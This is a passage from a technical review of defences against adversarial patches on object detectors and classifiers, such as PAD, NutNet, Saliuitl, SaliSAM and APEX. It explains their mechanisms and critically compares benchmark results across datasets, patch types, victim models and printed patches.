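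I(A; B) = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of positions at which window A has brightness a and window B has brightness b. The mutual information is zero if knowing the brightness in one window doesn't help predict the brightness in the other.

PAD's other cue is image quality. It saves the image again at several JPEG quality settings and measures how much each pixel changes. If someone pastes a patch saved at quality 60 into a photograph saved at quality 90, saving the result at 60 changes the patch less than its surroundings. PAD combines the map of these changes with the map from its first cue, then matches the result with regions from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general model that divides any picture into regions. It blackens the regions that match.

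These cues fail in different scenes. A poster on a wall is as unrelated to its surroundings as a patch is. A printed patch goes through the same camera and compression as the rest of the scene, so the difference in quality should largely disappear.

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces NutNet, which uses reconstruction error to stop both hiding and appearing attacks. Byrd Victorica and colleagues explain that its autoencoder learns to rebuild regions of clean images accurately and everything else badly. NutNet combines one mask based on the error in each region with another based on the change in each pixel, and turns the masked pixels grey. The method relies on patches looking unlike its training images. A harmless but unfamiliar object, such as a mural or a carnival costume, could therefore produce a high error, while an attacker's picture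 of a dog might produce a low one.

A defence doesn't have to cover the whole patch. A mask full of holes overlaps poorly with the patch but can still break up its pattern enough to make it harmless. This may be why NutNet did so well in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues even though it was only average at locating patches.

Newer methods continue to add cues. *AntiStyler*, from 2026, masks pixels with a "random" visual style and cleans up the mask with spatial filters.

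### Saliuitl and its rising thresholds

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an image activates the model. A patch works by producing a very strong response, so the most salient region is an obvious place to look for it, but in a clean photograph this region is often the main object. Naseer and colleagues tested digital watermarking, an older defence that covers the most salient region of every image, and found that it lowered a classifier's accuracy on clean photographs from 75.61% to 52.77%.

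Saliuitl avoids much of this damage by checking for an attack before covering anything. It also examines how the salient area changes as the threshold for salience rises, instead of relying on a single threshold.

The method runs the victim model and takes the output of a shallow layer, the first max-pooling layer, which still preserves the layout of the image. This output consists of many channels, each responding to a different visual feature. Saliuitl adds them together to get one feature map m. It then sets 20 thresholds,

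β_k = (k / 20) · max(m), for k = 0, 1, …, 19

and makes a binary map for each one, with a 1 wherever m is at least β_k and a 0 elsewhere.

The two 6-by-6 maps below show why this helps. They are identical except for a 3-by-3 block of cells where the second contains a patch.

```
Clean                      With patch
 2   7   3   5   1   4      2   7   3   5   1   4
 6   3  10   2   6   3      6   3  18  19  17   3
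 4   8   2   5   3   7      4   8  19  20  18   7
 1   5   4  12   2   4      1   5  17  19  18   4
 7   2   6   3   5   1      7   2   6   3   5   1
 3   4   1   8   4  10      3   4   1   8   4  10
```

The maximum is 12 in the clean map and 20 in the patched one. The example is kept short by using only four thresholds, at 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of each map's maximum. A cell is active if it has a 1 in the binary map.

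| Threshold | Active cells, clean | Clusters, clean | Active cells, patched | Clusters, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 1 | 36 | 1 |
| 25% | 27 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| 50% | 11 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

DBSCAN, a standard algorithm for grouping nearby points, finds the clusters. With Saliuitl's settings, a cell can start a cluster if at least three of the cells directly above, below, left and right of it are also active. In the clean map, the texture first splits into five clusters and then into isolated cells that don't count as clusters. In the patched map, the block stays a single cluster at every threshold, and at 75% nothing else is left.

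Saliuitl records four attributes of each binary map: the number of active cells, the number of clusters, and the mean and standard deviation of the clusters' internal distances. A cluster's internal distance is the average distance between its cells. For the example block, it is about 1.6 cells at both upper thresholds. With 20 thresholds, this gives 80 numbers, or four curves of 20 points each.

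A small neural network turns the curves into a score between 0 and 1. It has two convolutional layers, followed by two fully connected layers and an output. If the score reaches a chosen detection threshold, Saliuitl treats the image as attacked. Otherwise, it keeps the victim model's original output. The researchers trained this network on attacked images but tested it on attacks not used in training.

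To repair the image, Saliuitl goes through the thresholds from highest to lowest. At each one it discards isolated cells, inpaints the pixels that correspond to the remaining clusters and runs the victim model again. If the detector finds new objects, Saliuitl updates its output. In the example, it would inpaint the block's nine cells at 75% and again at 50%, where the tenth active cell is discarded because it is isolated. At 25% the cluster grows to 15 cells, or 42% of the map. The method stops once the cells marked for inpainting cover at least half of the image, or when it runs out of thresholds. For image classifiers it also stops as soon as the label changes.

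This procedure tries progressively larger regions, so it doesn't need an estimate of the patches' size, shape or number. It works best against hiding attacks because it updates the output when a new object appears. If a patch creates a false object and inpainting only removes that object, this rule alone doesn't change the output.

Saliuitl depends on patches producing compact, unusually strong responses in an early layer. A lit shop sign on a dark street could produce similar responses without an attack. The method also recovers fewer images when patches are triangular. Byrd Victorica and colleagues suspect the square filters in convolutional networks cause this. They tested only convolutional networks and left transformers to future work.

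### SaliSAM and the meaning of "training-free"

Feature maps are coarser than the image, so a mask made from them fits the edges of a patch badly. SaliSAM, which Pikoulis and colleagues describe in their report on the GuardAI project, combines a feature map with SAM's sharper outlines.

SaliSAM processes each image in two branches. In the saliency branch, it applies a set of thresholds to the victim model's feature maps to get one rough binary mask. In the other branch, SAM divides the whole image into segments without determining whether any of them is adversarial. SaliSAM then inpaints the segments that overlap the salient area. Suppose the rough mask covers most of a printed square on a jacket and extends onto the sleeve. If SAM outlines the square and the sleeve separately, SaliSAM can select the square and leave the sleeve unchanged.

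Pikoulis and colleagues report that images repaired this way lose less of their original content than those repaired by Saliuitl. This fits the design, because a SAM segment follows a visible edge, while Saliuitl's inpainted area grows in steps along the feature map. But the result depends on how SAM divides the image. SAM may include a patch that blends into a jacket in the same segment as the jacket, or split a patch with bold shapes into several segments, some of which fall outside the salient area.

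SaliSAM currently has no attack check, so it processes every image, including clean ones in which the most salient segment may be a real pedestrian. Digital watermarking has the same problem. The project plans to add a check, to apply SAM only to salient regions and to test smaller segmentation models.

The project calls SaliSAM training-free because its recovery module isn't trained on patches. This means it can't overfit to a particular set of patches, as a segmenter like SAC's can. But SaliSAM still relies on two trained networks, SAM and the victim model that supplies the saliency map, and it inherits their weaknesses. If SAM outlines objects badly in infrared or aerial images, SaliSAM will locate patches badly there too.

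By this definition, PAD is also training-free, but Saliuitl is not, because its small detector network was trained on attacked images. NutNet falls between them because it requires training an autoencoder, though mainly to model clean images.

Training-free methods still have settings to choose. For APEX, another training-free method, the developers tried 625 combinations of four settings and kept the one that located patches best, which they could measure only on images containing patches. The chosen settings can therefore favour patches like the ones in those images, though four numbers can hold far less information about a set of patches than a network's millions of parameters.

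### APEX

Small patches are hard to find with whole-image statistics. A 20-by-20-pixel patch fills 0.1% of a 640-by-640 frame, and a single tree can contain a much larger amount of unusual texture. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Wang, Ni and colleagues, calls this signal dilution. The paper's method, APEX, addresses it by examining only parts of the image where an object may be hidden.

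APEX finds these parts by running the victim detector with a confidence threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5 or more. A hiding attack rarely lowers a person's score close to zero, so the detector often still gives the person a low-confidence box. APEX merges overlapping boxes, gives priority to larger ones and crops the image to each remaining box.

This step misses a patch if no box contains it. With the threshold at 0.1, YOLOv3 found 96.84% of the labelled people in INRIA but only 80.88% of those in COCO. Nearly one person in five in COCO was therefore outside APEX's search area, unless a box for someone else included them. If an attacker lowered a person's score below 0.1, the search would also miss the patch unless another box contained it.

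Within each crop, APEX computes two heatmaps. For the blur heatmap, it blurs the crop, which weakens natural texture more than the large colour blocks of a patch. It then calculates the average mutual information E between each window and its neighbours, and weights the result by the local entropy H̃, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H_blur = E · (1 + 0.5 · H̃)

The boundary heatmap responds to abrupt edges. APEX computes the strength G and direction Θ of the brightness gradient at full, half and quarter resolution. At each scale s it applies the Laplacian Δ, which measures how much a value differs from those around it:

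B_s = α_θ · |ΔΘ_s| + α_g · |ΔG_s|

The weights α_θ and α_g set the influence of direction and strength. Averaging B_s over the three scales and normalising the result gives H_bnd. A long, smooth edge such as a lamp post has a steady direction, so it produces less heat than the corners and broken outlines of a patch. APEX gives the two heatmaps equal weight:

H_dual = 0.5 · H_blur + 0.5 · H_bnd

The explanation of the blur heatmap doesn't match its formula. Wang, Ni and colleagues write that mutual information drops sharply at a patch, but the formula gives more heat to windows with high mutual information, and APEX then keeps the hottest pixels. PAD's published formulas have the same inconsistency. The software may invert the map at some point.

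The formulas could also work as printed, because estimates of mutual information from small windows are biased. Two unrelated windows of random noise have a true mutual information of zero. But two windows of 10 × 10 pixels provide only 100 pairs of values, out of 256 × 256 possible combinations. Almost every pair is unique, so each value in one window seems to predict its partner in the other, and the formula gives nearly 6 bits. Two windows of flat sky give about 0. The estimate can therefore be high in a varied patch that is unrelated to its surroundings. If this is why the heatmap works, it is closer to Jedi's entropy map than its description suggests, and busy clothing should cause similar problems. In tests with printed patches, attacks on people protected by APEX succeeded somewhat more often when the people wore stripes or checks.

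APEX keeps the pixels above the 85th percentile of H_dual and removes small, isolated areas. Because the threshold is a percentile, about 15% of the pixels in every crop pass it, even in a clean image. SAM segments then provide a stricter test. For each segment M_k, APEX calculates the share that the remaining hot area B covers,

r_k = area(M_k ∩ B) / area(M_k)

and accepts the segment as a patch if r_k is above 0.7. Suppose a patch covers 2,000 pixels of a jacket with 10,000, and only the patch is hot. If SAM outlines the patch separately, r_k is 1 and APEX removes it. If SAM returns the jacket as a single segment, r_k is 0.2 and the patch stays.

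Wang, Ni and colleagues switched off each part in turn to see what it contributed. Against patches with abstract patterns, the full method located 82.42% of the patches with a false positive rate of 5.63%. Without the blur heatmap, it located only 61.90%. Without the boundary heatmap, it located 93.72%, but the false positive rate rose to 23.97%. The blur heatmap therefore helps the method find patches, and the boundary heatmap mainly rejects false candidates, though it also rejects some real patches.

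Finally, APEX enlarges the mask slightly and fills it using LaMa, a pretrained inpainting network. Without the enlargement, a thin rim of the patch could remain and influence the filling. The team reports that APEX fails on abstract paintings, blurred infrared images, extremely dark scenes and patches shaped like a person. In paintings, the brushwork resembles a patch, and the detector often doesn't recognise the painted people, so there is no box to guide the search. When a patch is shaped like a person, SAM may not separate it correctly from the real person.

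### Ways to fill the masked region

Blackening the patch is the simplest repair, and SAC and PAD both use it. Jing and colleagues argue that if the mask is accurate, the filling only has to stop the patch from influencing the detector. A black square does that, but it also adds four sharp edges, still hides whatever the patch hid, and may look unlike anything in the detector's training images. In the QCar test, the larger plain black or white squares lowered the detector's confidence in a stop sign at short range. NutNet's grey filling has a similar drawback, since plain grey squares also disrupted detection in GuardAI's aerial tests.

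Blurring doesn't require a precise mask and preserves some of the underlying colours. It removes fine detail first, so it works against noisy patches, but the broad, smooth shapes of patches made for printing are harder to blur away. Blurring the whole image also reduces accuracy on clean images. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, a Gaussian blur raised a classifier's accuracy under attack from 11.00% to 59.52% but lowered it on clean images from 75.61% to 61.75%.

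Inpainting estimates the missing pixels from those around them. Saliuitl uses biharmonic inpainting, which finds the smooth surface u that satisfies

Δ²u = 0

inside the hole and joins the surrounding pixels without a jump in brightness or slope. Along a single row of pixels, the solution is a cubic curve between the two ends. It suits a small hole in a plain shirt, but a zebra crossing that passes through the hole turns into a grey smear. Jedi's method, coherence transport, carries lines and edges into the hole from its border. LaMa has learned from many images how structures usually continue, and it draws on a wide area around the hole, so it can extend a crossing or the outline of a shoulder more convincingly.

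Diffusion models produce the most detailed repairs. They learn to turn noise into a realistic image in small steps. Purification adds noise to the attacked image and has the model remove it, in the hope that the adversarial pattern disappears along with the noise. Obscuring a patch takes a lot of noise, which also erases real details. GuardAI's VisionGuard, a diffusion method, lowered a classifier's accuracy on clean aerial photographs from 87.14% to 70.86%. It was tested against faint noise spread over the image, so the results don't show how well it would remove a patch.

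*DisPatch* (2025) regenerates the whole image but uses the new pixels only where its detection step marks an attack. This limits the damage, because the rest of the image keeps the camera's original pixels.

Wang, Ni and colleagues chose LaMa over diffusion because diffusion needs many steps and may invent objects. For a machine that acts on detections, a plain but predictable fill may be safer than a detailed one. An invented pedestrian that looks realistic could make a car brake, while a slightly blurred shirt does little harm to a person detector.

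### What a repair can and cannot restore

Inpainting can make a hidden person detectable again because a hiding patch usually covers only part of the body, and the detector can recognise the person from the rest once the patch is gone. A smooth fill of roughly the right colour is often enough, even if it doesn't reproduce the shirt underneath, provided the fill doesn't also disrupt the detector.

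The pixels under the patch are lost, though, and no method can recover them from that image alone. Take two clean scenes, x₁ and x₂, that differ only in the area under the mask. The same patch p in the same place makes them identical:

A(x₁, p) = A(x₂, p)

Two clean scenes can become the same image once a patch covers the region where they differ. A recovery method that takes only that image as input must return the same output for both scenes. If the victim model gives different outputs for the two clean scenes, the method is wrong about at least one of them. This applies to every way of filling in the patched region, and to methods that correct the output without repairing the image.

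Suppose a sticker covers the first digit of a speed-limit sign, leaving only the zero visible. The sign may have shown 30 or 80. Inpainting can restore the round white surface and red border, and a detector may again report a speed-limit sign. A powerful inpainting model might also draw a perfect 3, but that digit would be a guess based on which signs are common. It would hide the gap from the planner and from anyone who reviews the footage later, whereas covering the sticker with a black square would leave the gap visible.

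A similar problem arises when the mask covers the whole object. If SAM treats a patch and the pedestrian wearing it as one segment, inpainting replaces both with pavement. The detector would then miss the pedestrian, as the attacker intended, and a better inpainting model would remove the pedestrian more thoroughly. Wang, Ni and colleagues found a partial version of this error in tests with printed patches, where PAD often blackened parts of people's bodies by mistake.

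When an adversarial texture covers a person's entire coat and trousers, even a perfectly accurate mask leaves little more than a head, hands and shoes. The detector would have to recognise the person from those, because filling the masked area could only repeat what surrounds it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, earlier defences against physical attacks had only been evaluated on patches.

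## Benchmark comparisons across datasets and kinds of patch

To be useful on a car or drone, a recovery method has to generalise to new images, patch designs and victim models, and to physical conditions such as printing, distance and light. A method that manages one of these may still fail at another. SAC, for example, repaired many digital patches in one study but had no effect on a printed patch of the same type. A method's ranking also depends on the measure used, and can be near the top in one comparison and near the bottom in another.

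### Saliuitl on four datasets

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested Saliuitl on object detection with YOLOv2, using INRIA and Pascal VOC, and on image classification with ResNet-50, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In the single-patch detection test, the patch covered 20% of one object's box. The double attack split that area between two patches, and the triangular attack used half of a square twice as large. The multi-object attack put a patch on every object the detector had found.

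The table gives Saliuitl's recovery rate, followed by its lost prediction rate.

| Patch | INRIA | VOC | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 59.1% / 1.5% | 54.0% / 2.9% | 88.7% / 0.7% | 97.4% / 0.1% |
| Double | 38.7% / 0% | 53.8% / 1.3% | 85.4% / 0.6% | 97.9% / 0.1% |
| Triangular | 47.4% / 5.3% | 42.4% / 3.5% | 50.7% / 6.1% | 85.7% / 0% |
| One on every object | 47.5% / 0% | 39.6% / 1.0% | – | – |

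Classification is easier to defend than detection, because the defence has to restore only one label rather than every object the patch hid. This may explain why the rates fall further when every object carries a patch.

On INRIA, two patches appeared much harder to repair than one, but those results come from only 66 and 62 photographs. The VOC results are more reliable because the same attacks succeeded on about 1,400 and 1,280 images, and there splitting the patch made almost no difference. Triangular patches lowered the recovery rate on all four datasets, but they were also weak attacks because the team cut them from square patches without optimising them again. On ImageNet they fooled the classifier on 8.9% of images, compared with 89.6% for the square patch. Each recovery rate covers only the images on which that attack worked, so the rows differ in their images as well as in patch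 shape.

Some methods performed worse on new patch shapes. On VOC, NutNet recovered 16.4% of images with single patches and 1.7% of those with triangular ones, while PAD's recovery rate fell from 29.4% to 15.0%. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence that doesn't detect patches by their appearance, recovered about 64% in both cases.

These are each method's best results, because the team tried many settings and reported the one with the best trade-off for each attack. A deployed device has to use one setting without knowing which attack it will face.

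The results are good evidence that Saliuitl generalises to a new patch design, but only to one. For the object detection tests, Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained its attack-checking network with an abstract patch and tested it with "Princess", a natural-looking patch from the DM-NAP method. They trained a separate network for each dataset, using 123 images from INRIA and 1,003 from VOC, so the results don't show whether a network trained on one dataset would work on another.

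### SaliSAM and two different denominators

SaliSAM needs no training on patches, so it should adapt to new datasets more easily. Pikoulis and colleagues compared it with Saliuitl on the 288 INRIA test photographs and 500 VOC images, again with YOLOv2 as the victim model.

| Patch | INRIA: Saliuitl | INRIA: SaliSAM | VOC: Saliuitl | VOC: SaliSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.7812 | 0.8576 | 0.4615 | 0.5627 |
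| Double | 0.8368 | 0.8160 | 0.3866 | 0.4674 |
| Triangular | 0.8509 | 0.8888 | 0.7085 | 0.7490 |
| One on every object | 0.7639 | 0.7847 | 0.2854 | 0.3684 |
| Lost prediction rate | 0 | 0.0104 | 0.0121 | 0.0243 |

SaliSAM had a higher recovery rate than Saliuitl in seven of the eight tests, the exception being double patches on INRIA. It also lost more clean predictions on both datasets, so the project's statement that SaliSAM "consistently" outperformed Saliuitl is too strong.

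Saliuitl's recovery rate of 0.7812 for single patches is much higher than the 0.5909 in its own paper, although both tests used the INRIA test set. The two rates most likely have different denominators. In the original paper, the single patch fooled the detector on 66 photographs, and Saliuitl recovered 39 of them, which gives 0.5909. No whole number out of 66 gives 0.7812 or 0.8576, but 225 and 247 out of 288 do, if the last digit can be cut off instead of rounded. On the same basis, all of the eight INRIA recovery rates except Saliuitl's 0.8509 for triangular patches fit a whole number out of 288. An arbitrary four-digit rate would fit only about one time in twenty. Seven of the eight VOC rates similarly fit a total of 494 of the 500 images.

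This is an inference from the arithmetic, because Pikoulis and colleagues define the recovery rate as a share of effectively attacked images, as the original paper does, but don't report how many there were. If the denominator was 288, either the attack succeeded on every photograph or the rate also includes photographs on which it failed. Including those failures would inflate the scores badly. With the single-patch attack from the Saliuitl paper, a detector with no defence would get 222 of the 288 photographs right and score 0.77.

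The patch may also have differed. A label on the project's example images includes the words "objectness patch", which could mean the abstract patch used to train Saliuitl's network. If so, the test was easier for Saliuitl than the one in its own paper.

The two methods can still be usefully compared because both ran on the same images. If the denominator was 288, SaliSAM recovered 22 more images than Saliuitl with single patches and 6 fewer with double patches. SaliSAM also lost 3 clean predictions, while Saliuitl lost none. A difference of three images could be chance, but SaliSAM also lost more on VOC, about 12 against 6. Its design would be expected to cause more losses, since it repairs every clean image without first checking for an attack.

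### New scenes

INRIA and VOC consist mostly of photographs taken near ground level, so this comparison doesn't show how well SaliSAM would work on aerial images, where a patch can cover the whole object. This limitation matters for GuardAI because it is partly a drone project.

Wang and colleagues tested APEX on street scenes in sun, rain and fog, by day and by night. APEX located 71.93% of the patches on average, compared with 62.19% for PAD, 43.88% for Jedi and 39.21% for SAC. The patches were digital, so rain, fog and darkness did not wet, blur or dim them as they would a real patch.

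Abstract paintings were harder for APEX. It lowered the attack success rate from 71.52% to 17.65%, but its false positive rate was 27.52%. This suggests that APEX may also damage images of murals, posters and brightly patterned shopfronts, which drones are more likely to encounter.

Some defences give worse results than no defence when both the scenes and the task change. In *False Positives Matter* (2026), Jing, Wang and colleagues tested six defences on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, using a model that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. With the smaller of two patches, the average IoU between the predicted and real regions was 55.41% without a defence, 52.26% with NutNet and 51.72% with Jedi. Both defences had found every patch, so the loss probably came from removing other parts of the images. The team's own method, SATED, raised the score to 62.01%.

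### Ordinary, naturalistic and infrared patches

Wang and colleagues compared APEX with five other defences on eight digital patches. Three were ordinary patches with abstract patterns, three were naturalistic ones, such as pictures of dogs or flowers, and two were infrared patches, which disrupt the image from a thermal camera. One infrared patch imitates a group of small bulbs, and the other imitates a pattern of insulating material that resembles a QR code. The table shows the mAP of YOLOv3, averaged over the patches of each kind.

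| Defence | Ordinary | Naturalistic | Infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| LGS | 50% | 43% | 48% |
| SAC | 75% | 51% | 54% |
| Jedi | 61% | 59% | 42% |
| ObjectSeeker | 58% | 47% | 36% |
| PAD | 85% | 67% | 51% |
| APEX | 86% | 79% | 67% |

APEX was barely better than PAD on ordinary patches, but led it by 12 points on naturalistic patches and 16 on infrared ones. Across five detectors and eight patches, another method beat APEX in 3 of 40 comparisons. SAC's performance dropped sharply on naturalistic patches, as expected of a network trained on noisy patterns.

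Infrared images lack colour and much of the fine texture that several methods rely on. APEX also made more mistakes on them. In a separate test of its components, the false positive rate was 19.46% for infrared patches and 5.63% for ordinary ones. The team tested infrared patches only digitally, because real ones require extra hardware. The results are therefore weak evidence about attacks that use warm bulbs or insulating clothing in front of a real thermal camera.

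Jedi restored many detections without marking the patches accurately, probably because a partial mask was enough. Its masks reached an IoU above 0.5 with only 4.91% of DM-NAP patches, but it raised YOLOv3's mAP on DM-NAP images from 23.29% to 70.34%.

Zheng and colleagues got a different result for naturalistic patches. Defences raised the average precision for people only a little on these patches. NutNet, for example, added 7 to 10 points on two naturalistic patches, compared with 31 to 38 on three ordinary ones. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a failure of the defences, but the naturalistic patches had done less damage, so there was less for the defences to recover. Without a defence, average precision was 71% to 73% with the naturalistic patches and 34% to 44% with the ordinary ones. With NutNet, it was still higher with the naturalistic patches (about 81%) than with the ordinary ones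 (68% to 80%).

Some methods did fail on naturalistic patches. SAC's mask had almost no overlap with them and didn't improve detection at all. The same two types of patch were among the strongest attacks in APEX's test, so a patch's strength depends heavily on the test setup. A defence's gains on "naturalistic patches" can be compared across studies only if the undefended scores are similar.

### Training on more patches

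Zheng and colleagues found that the overall distribution of visual features in naturalistic patches is far from that in ordinary ones. A defence trained on ordinary patches may therefore miss naturalistic ones because it has seen nothing similar. They also measured fine, noisy detail and found little difference between the two kinds, although a lack of such detail is a common explanation for why naturalistic patches are hard to defend against.

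The team tested this idea by retraining three defences, SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, on its larger set of patches. Average precision rose by 15.09 points on average over seven kinds of patch. Two of the seven, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, were absent from the training data and are the real test of generalisation:

| Defence | AdvCloak before / after | AdvTshirt before / after |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17% / 71.29% | 34.27% / 64.47% |
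| Ad-YOLO | 18.29% / 22.36% | 8.19% / 37.53% |
| NAPGuard | 52.21% / 73.16% | 50.21% / 70.89% |

The average gain depends heavily on SAC's 67-point improvement on AdvCloak. The median gain over all 21 combinations of defence and patch was about 8 points. More varied training helps with unfamiliar patches, but it didn't help Ad-YOLO much on AdvCloak.

*The Unseen Adversaries* examines the smaller task of detecting whether an image contains a patch. Its researchers trained a classifier on one of ten patches and tested it on the other nine. The best classifier for familiar patches was about 99% accurate. The best one for unfamiliar patches reached only 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. On COCO, that classifier's average accuracy ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on the training patch. A recovery method whose attack check was trained on a single patch could have the same problem, although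 Saliuitl's check did work on an unfamiliar patch.

The study also added three kinds of natural noise, such as the random speckle of a camera in poor light. Accuracy on unfamiliar patches fell by a further 5 to 6 percentage points. The noise also made the patches more effective. For the classifier ResNet-50, the attack success rate rose from 7.04% with a patch alone to 30.34% with a patch and noise. This rate seems to count only cases where the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, because it is much lower than the share of images the models got wrong. Noise alone would rarely produce that answer, so the noise and the patch probably reinforced each other. The study didn't test recovery, but at night a recovery method may face attacks that are both stronger and harder to find.

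### Different victim models

A defence that repairs the image should in principle work with any detector. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 11 detectors, using patches optimised against each one. Across the 11, average precision for people averaged 30.74% without a defence, 76.53% with NutNet, 76.12% with PAD and 75.94% with NAPGuard.

Results varied widely between detectors, which the averages do not show. NAPGuard was best on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, NutNet on YOLOv2 and CenterNet, and PAD on the transformer-based DDETR. NutNet, the best method overall, slightly reduced average precision on YOLOv7, from 65.14% without a defence to 63.66%. The patches had done relatively little damage to YOLOv7, so NutNet had less precision to recover but could still do as much harm.

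The worst case also matters, because an attacker can choose the patch. Across all detectors and patches, the lowest average precision was 55.79% with NutNet, 46.93% with NAPGuard and 40.99% with PAD. By this measure NutNet has a clear lead that the averages don't show.

The same study found only small declines as the number of patches grew. With NutNet, YOLOv3's average precision was 87.42% with one patch and 82.09% with three. In Saliuitl's test on INRIA, however, a second patch cut NutNet's recovery rate from 31.8% to 9.7%. Several differences between the tests could explain the larger drop. Zheng and colleagues used an ordinary patch, while Byrd Victorica and colleagues used a naturalistic one. Average precision also counts every person found, whereas a picture doesn't count towards the recovery rate if even one person in it is still missing.

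### Printed patches

Wang and colleagues printed one ordinary patch, AdvPatch, as a 28 cm square and filmed people wearing it from one and three metres away. The table gives attack success rates averaged over five detectors, and lower rates are better for the defender.

| Defence | 1 metre | 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| LGS | 17.6% | 14.9% |
| SAC | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| PAD | 12.6% | 9.7% |
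| Jedi | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| APEX | 2.8% | 1.2% |

Attack success rates with SAC matched the undefended ones to two decimal places on every detector at both distances, so SAC probably removed no patches. But on digital versions of AdvPatch, it had raised YOLOv3's mAP from 38.51% to 76.28%. Printing and filming change a patch's colours and texture, so SAC's network may have failed to detect the patches. A fault in how the team ran SAC could also explain the exact match.

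SAC can work on printed patches with suitable training. On APRICOT, a public set of photographs of printed patches, Jing and colleagues found that a specially trained SAC lowered the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%. SATED lowered it to 2.25% without such training.

Jedi nearly matched APEX on the printed patch and was slightly better in one of the ten comparisons. This is surprising because APEX led it by 15 points on AdvPatch with YOLOv3 in the digital tests. The printed attack succeeded in fewer than 30% of frames even without a defence, and several methods may be able to stop such a weak attack easily. The test also used only one pattern, worn by two people. Many frames were nearly identical because the team took 20 from each second of video, so small differences in the rates mean little.

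APEX kept the attack success rate low under different lighting. With YOLOv3 at three metres, the rate was 1.86% in a hallway, 3.98% on a balcony and 3.21% outdoors. It was higher when people wore striped (6.28%) or checked (6.97%) clothes. These tests only cover people standing nearby, so they don't show how well APEX would work for a person 30 metres ahead of a moving car.

PAD did worse on printed patches than its digital results suggested, because it often masked parts of people's bodies. Zheng and colleagues found the same error in their physical tests. There, LGS and NAPGuard removed the printed patch effectively, and several methods overtook PAD. All defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera directly, which is how a pedestrian often appears to an approaching car.

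### How the measure changes the ranking

PAD ranked second to APEX on ordinary and naturalistic patches in APEX's digital test, which scored attacked images, but it spoiled the output on 30.3% of clean images in Saliuitl's test. The single-patch results on INRIA show how much the choice of measure matters. Normalised mAP is relative to the undefended score on clean images.

| Defence | Recovery rate | Lost prediction rate | Normalised mAP, attacked | Normalised mAP, clean |
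|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker | 65.2% | 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Saliuitl | 59.1% | 1.5% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| NutNet | 31.8% | 15.2% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| PAD | 31.8% | 30.3% | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Jedi | 30.3% | 45.5% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| FNS | 15.2% | 6.1% | 0.73 | 0.92 |

ObjectSeeker has the highest recovery rate but the fourth-highest mAP on attacked images. It produces duplicate boxes and boxes around objects that don't exist, which lower its mAP but not recovery rate. FNS, which dampens unusually strong responses inside the victim model, has the lowest recovery rate and the highest mAP on attacked images. FNS may restore many objects without restoring every object in a picture. The more important measure depends on the use. A car that brakes for every box needs a detector that produces few false ones, but false boxes may be acceptable in a search drone if it misses fewer people.

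Evidence conflicts on how much PAD reduces detection accuracy on clean images. Jing and colleagues, who include two of PAD's designers, also used INRIA photographs and found almost no loss. With Faster R-CNN, mAP was 97.1% without a defence and 97.0% with PAD. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used YOLOv2, tried different settings for PAD, and scored only the clean versions of images on which the attack had worked. The detector's confidence scores for objects in those images were probably lower, so a misplaced mask could more easily make it miss one. Nobody has repeated both tests with the same detector, settings and images.

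A defense can also damage the image while mAP stays stable. Jing and colleagues counted an image as having a noticeable false positive if the wrongly marked area exceeded 10% of the correctly marked patch area. With a flower-shaped patch, this happened in 99.65% of images for NutNet, 87.50% for PAD and 1.04% for SATED, although NutNet and SATED each found roughly 85% of the patches. The wrongly removed areas included faces and shop windows. A person detector may not need those, but a driver monitoring system or a sign reader might.

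SATED avoids many of these errors because it uses a vision-language model to judge whether a suspicious object belongs in the scene. SAC also had few false positives with the flower patch (5.90% of images), but mainly because it marked so little, and it found only 4.11% of the patches. A low false positive rate is therefore meaningful only when reported with the share of patches found.

### The hourly cost of false alarms

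A camera at 30 frames per second records 108,000 frames an hour. With its lost prediction rate of 0.0104 on INRIA, SaliSAM would lose predictions in about 1,120 of them. PAD, with its rate in Saliuitl's test, would lose predictions in about 32,700, or about 18 minutes of video. Both figures assume that clean frames on the road are as difficult as the test photographs.

Saliuitl lost no clean predictions in GuardAI's INRIA test, but 288 images are too few to show that it is safe. A method that loses clean predictions at a true rate of 1% would still have about a 6% chance of losing none in this test, and on the road it would lose them in more than 1,000 frames an hour.

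The effect also depends on how the errors are spread over time. If the 1,120 bad frames occur singly, about one every three seconds, a tracker that keeps an object for six missed frames would bridge each gap. But neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to cluster. All 1,120 could fall within 37 seconds of driving behind a lorry with a brightly painted door, as the method keeps erasing the door and the detector keeps missing the lorry. Collections of unrelated photographs can't show which pattern is more typical, so testing this would take hours of ordinary video with no patch in it.

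## Attackers who know the defence, and proofs that hold against them

Researchers optimised most of the patches in these benchmarks to fool a detector, without considering any defence. An attacker who has read the paper on a defence can optimise a patch to fool the detector and defeat the defence at the same time. A high recovery rate on existing patches therefore shows only how well a defence works against attackers who don't know about it.

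Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, measured how much an attacker gains by optimising patches against feature norm clipping (FNC), a defence that limits how strongly any part of an image can activate the detector. They pasted square patches onto pedestrians from the INRIA dataset and attacked a Faster R-CNN detector. At the usual patch size, average precision was at least 53% with FNC and 37% without it. They then made the sides of the patches 50% longer. FNC kept average precision above 60% against large patches optimised on the undefended detector, but gave no improvement against large patches optimised with FNC in place.

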